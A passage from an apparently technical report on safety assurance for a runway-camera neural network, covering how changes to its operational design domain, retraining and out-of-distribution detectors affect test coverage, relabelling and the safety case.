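| Add the sun's direction, in four ranges | 2,112 cells become 8,448, and every old image needs a new label | Earlier tests may have covered only one direction |
| Raise the rain limit from 5 to 10 mm per hour | No images exist for the added range | No tests exist there either |
| Exclude a low sun over a wet runway | Some training images now lie outside the ODD | The overall failure rate needs new weights, and the aircraft must show that it recognises the exclusion |
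| Retrain the network on images of glare | The training distribution changes | Earlier results belong to a different network |

Engineers can sometimes relabel old images easily. For example, they can work out the sun's direction from the time, the place and the runway's heading, but they cannot reconstruct how much rubber covered the markings unless it is visible in the image.

Retraining affects the monitors as well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that a detection can lead developers to retrain both the model and the detector, and to revise the safety case, including the ODD. If developers add images of glare to the training set, the updated detector will tend to treat glare as normal and stop raising the alarm, even if the model still fails on some of those images. Developers therefore have to show that the model has improved on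 glare before they let the detector stop flagging it.

A region derived from data changes in a similar way. New records change the spacing between samples, which changes the reach of every sample, so the boundary can move even where there are no new records. The threshold then needs recalibration with held-back samples. Christensen and colleagues leave a controlled, certifiable way of making such updates to future work.

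Narrowing an ODD is usually faster than extending it. The airline could forbid using the camera on wet runways under a low sun on the same day as the crew's report, but lifting the restriction would require new images, a retrained network and further tests.
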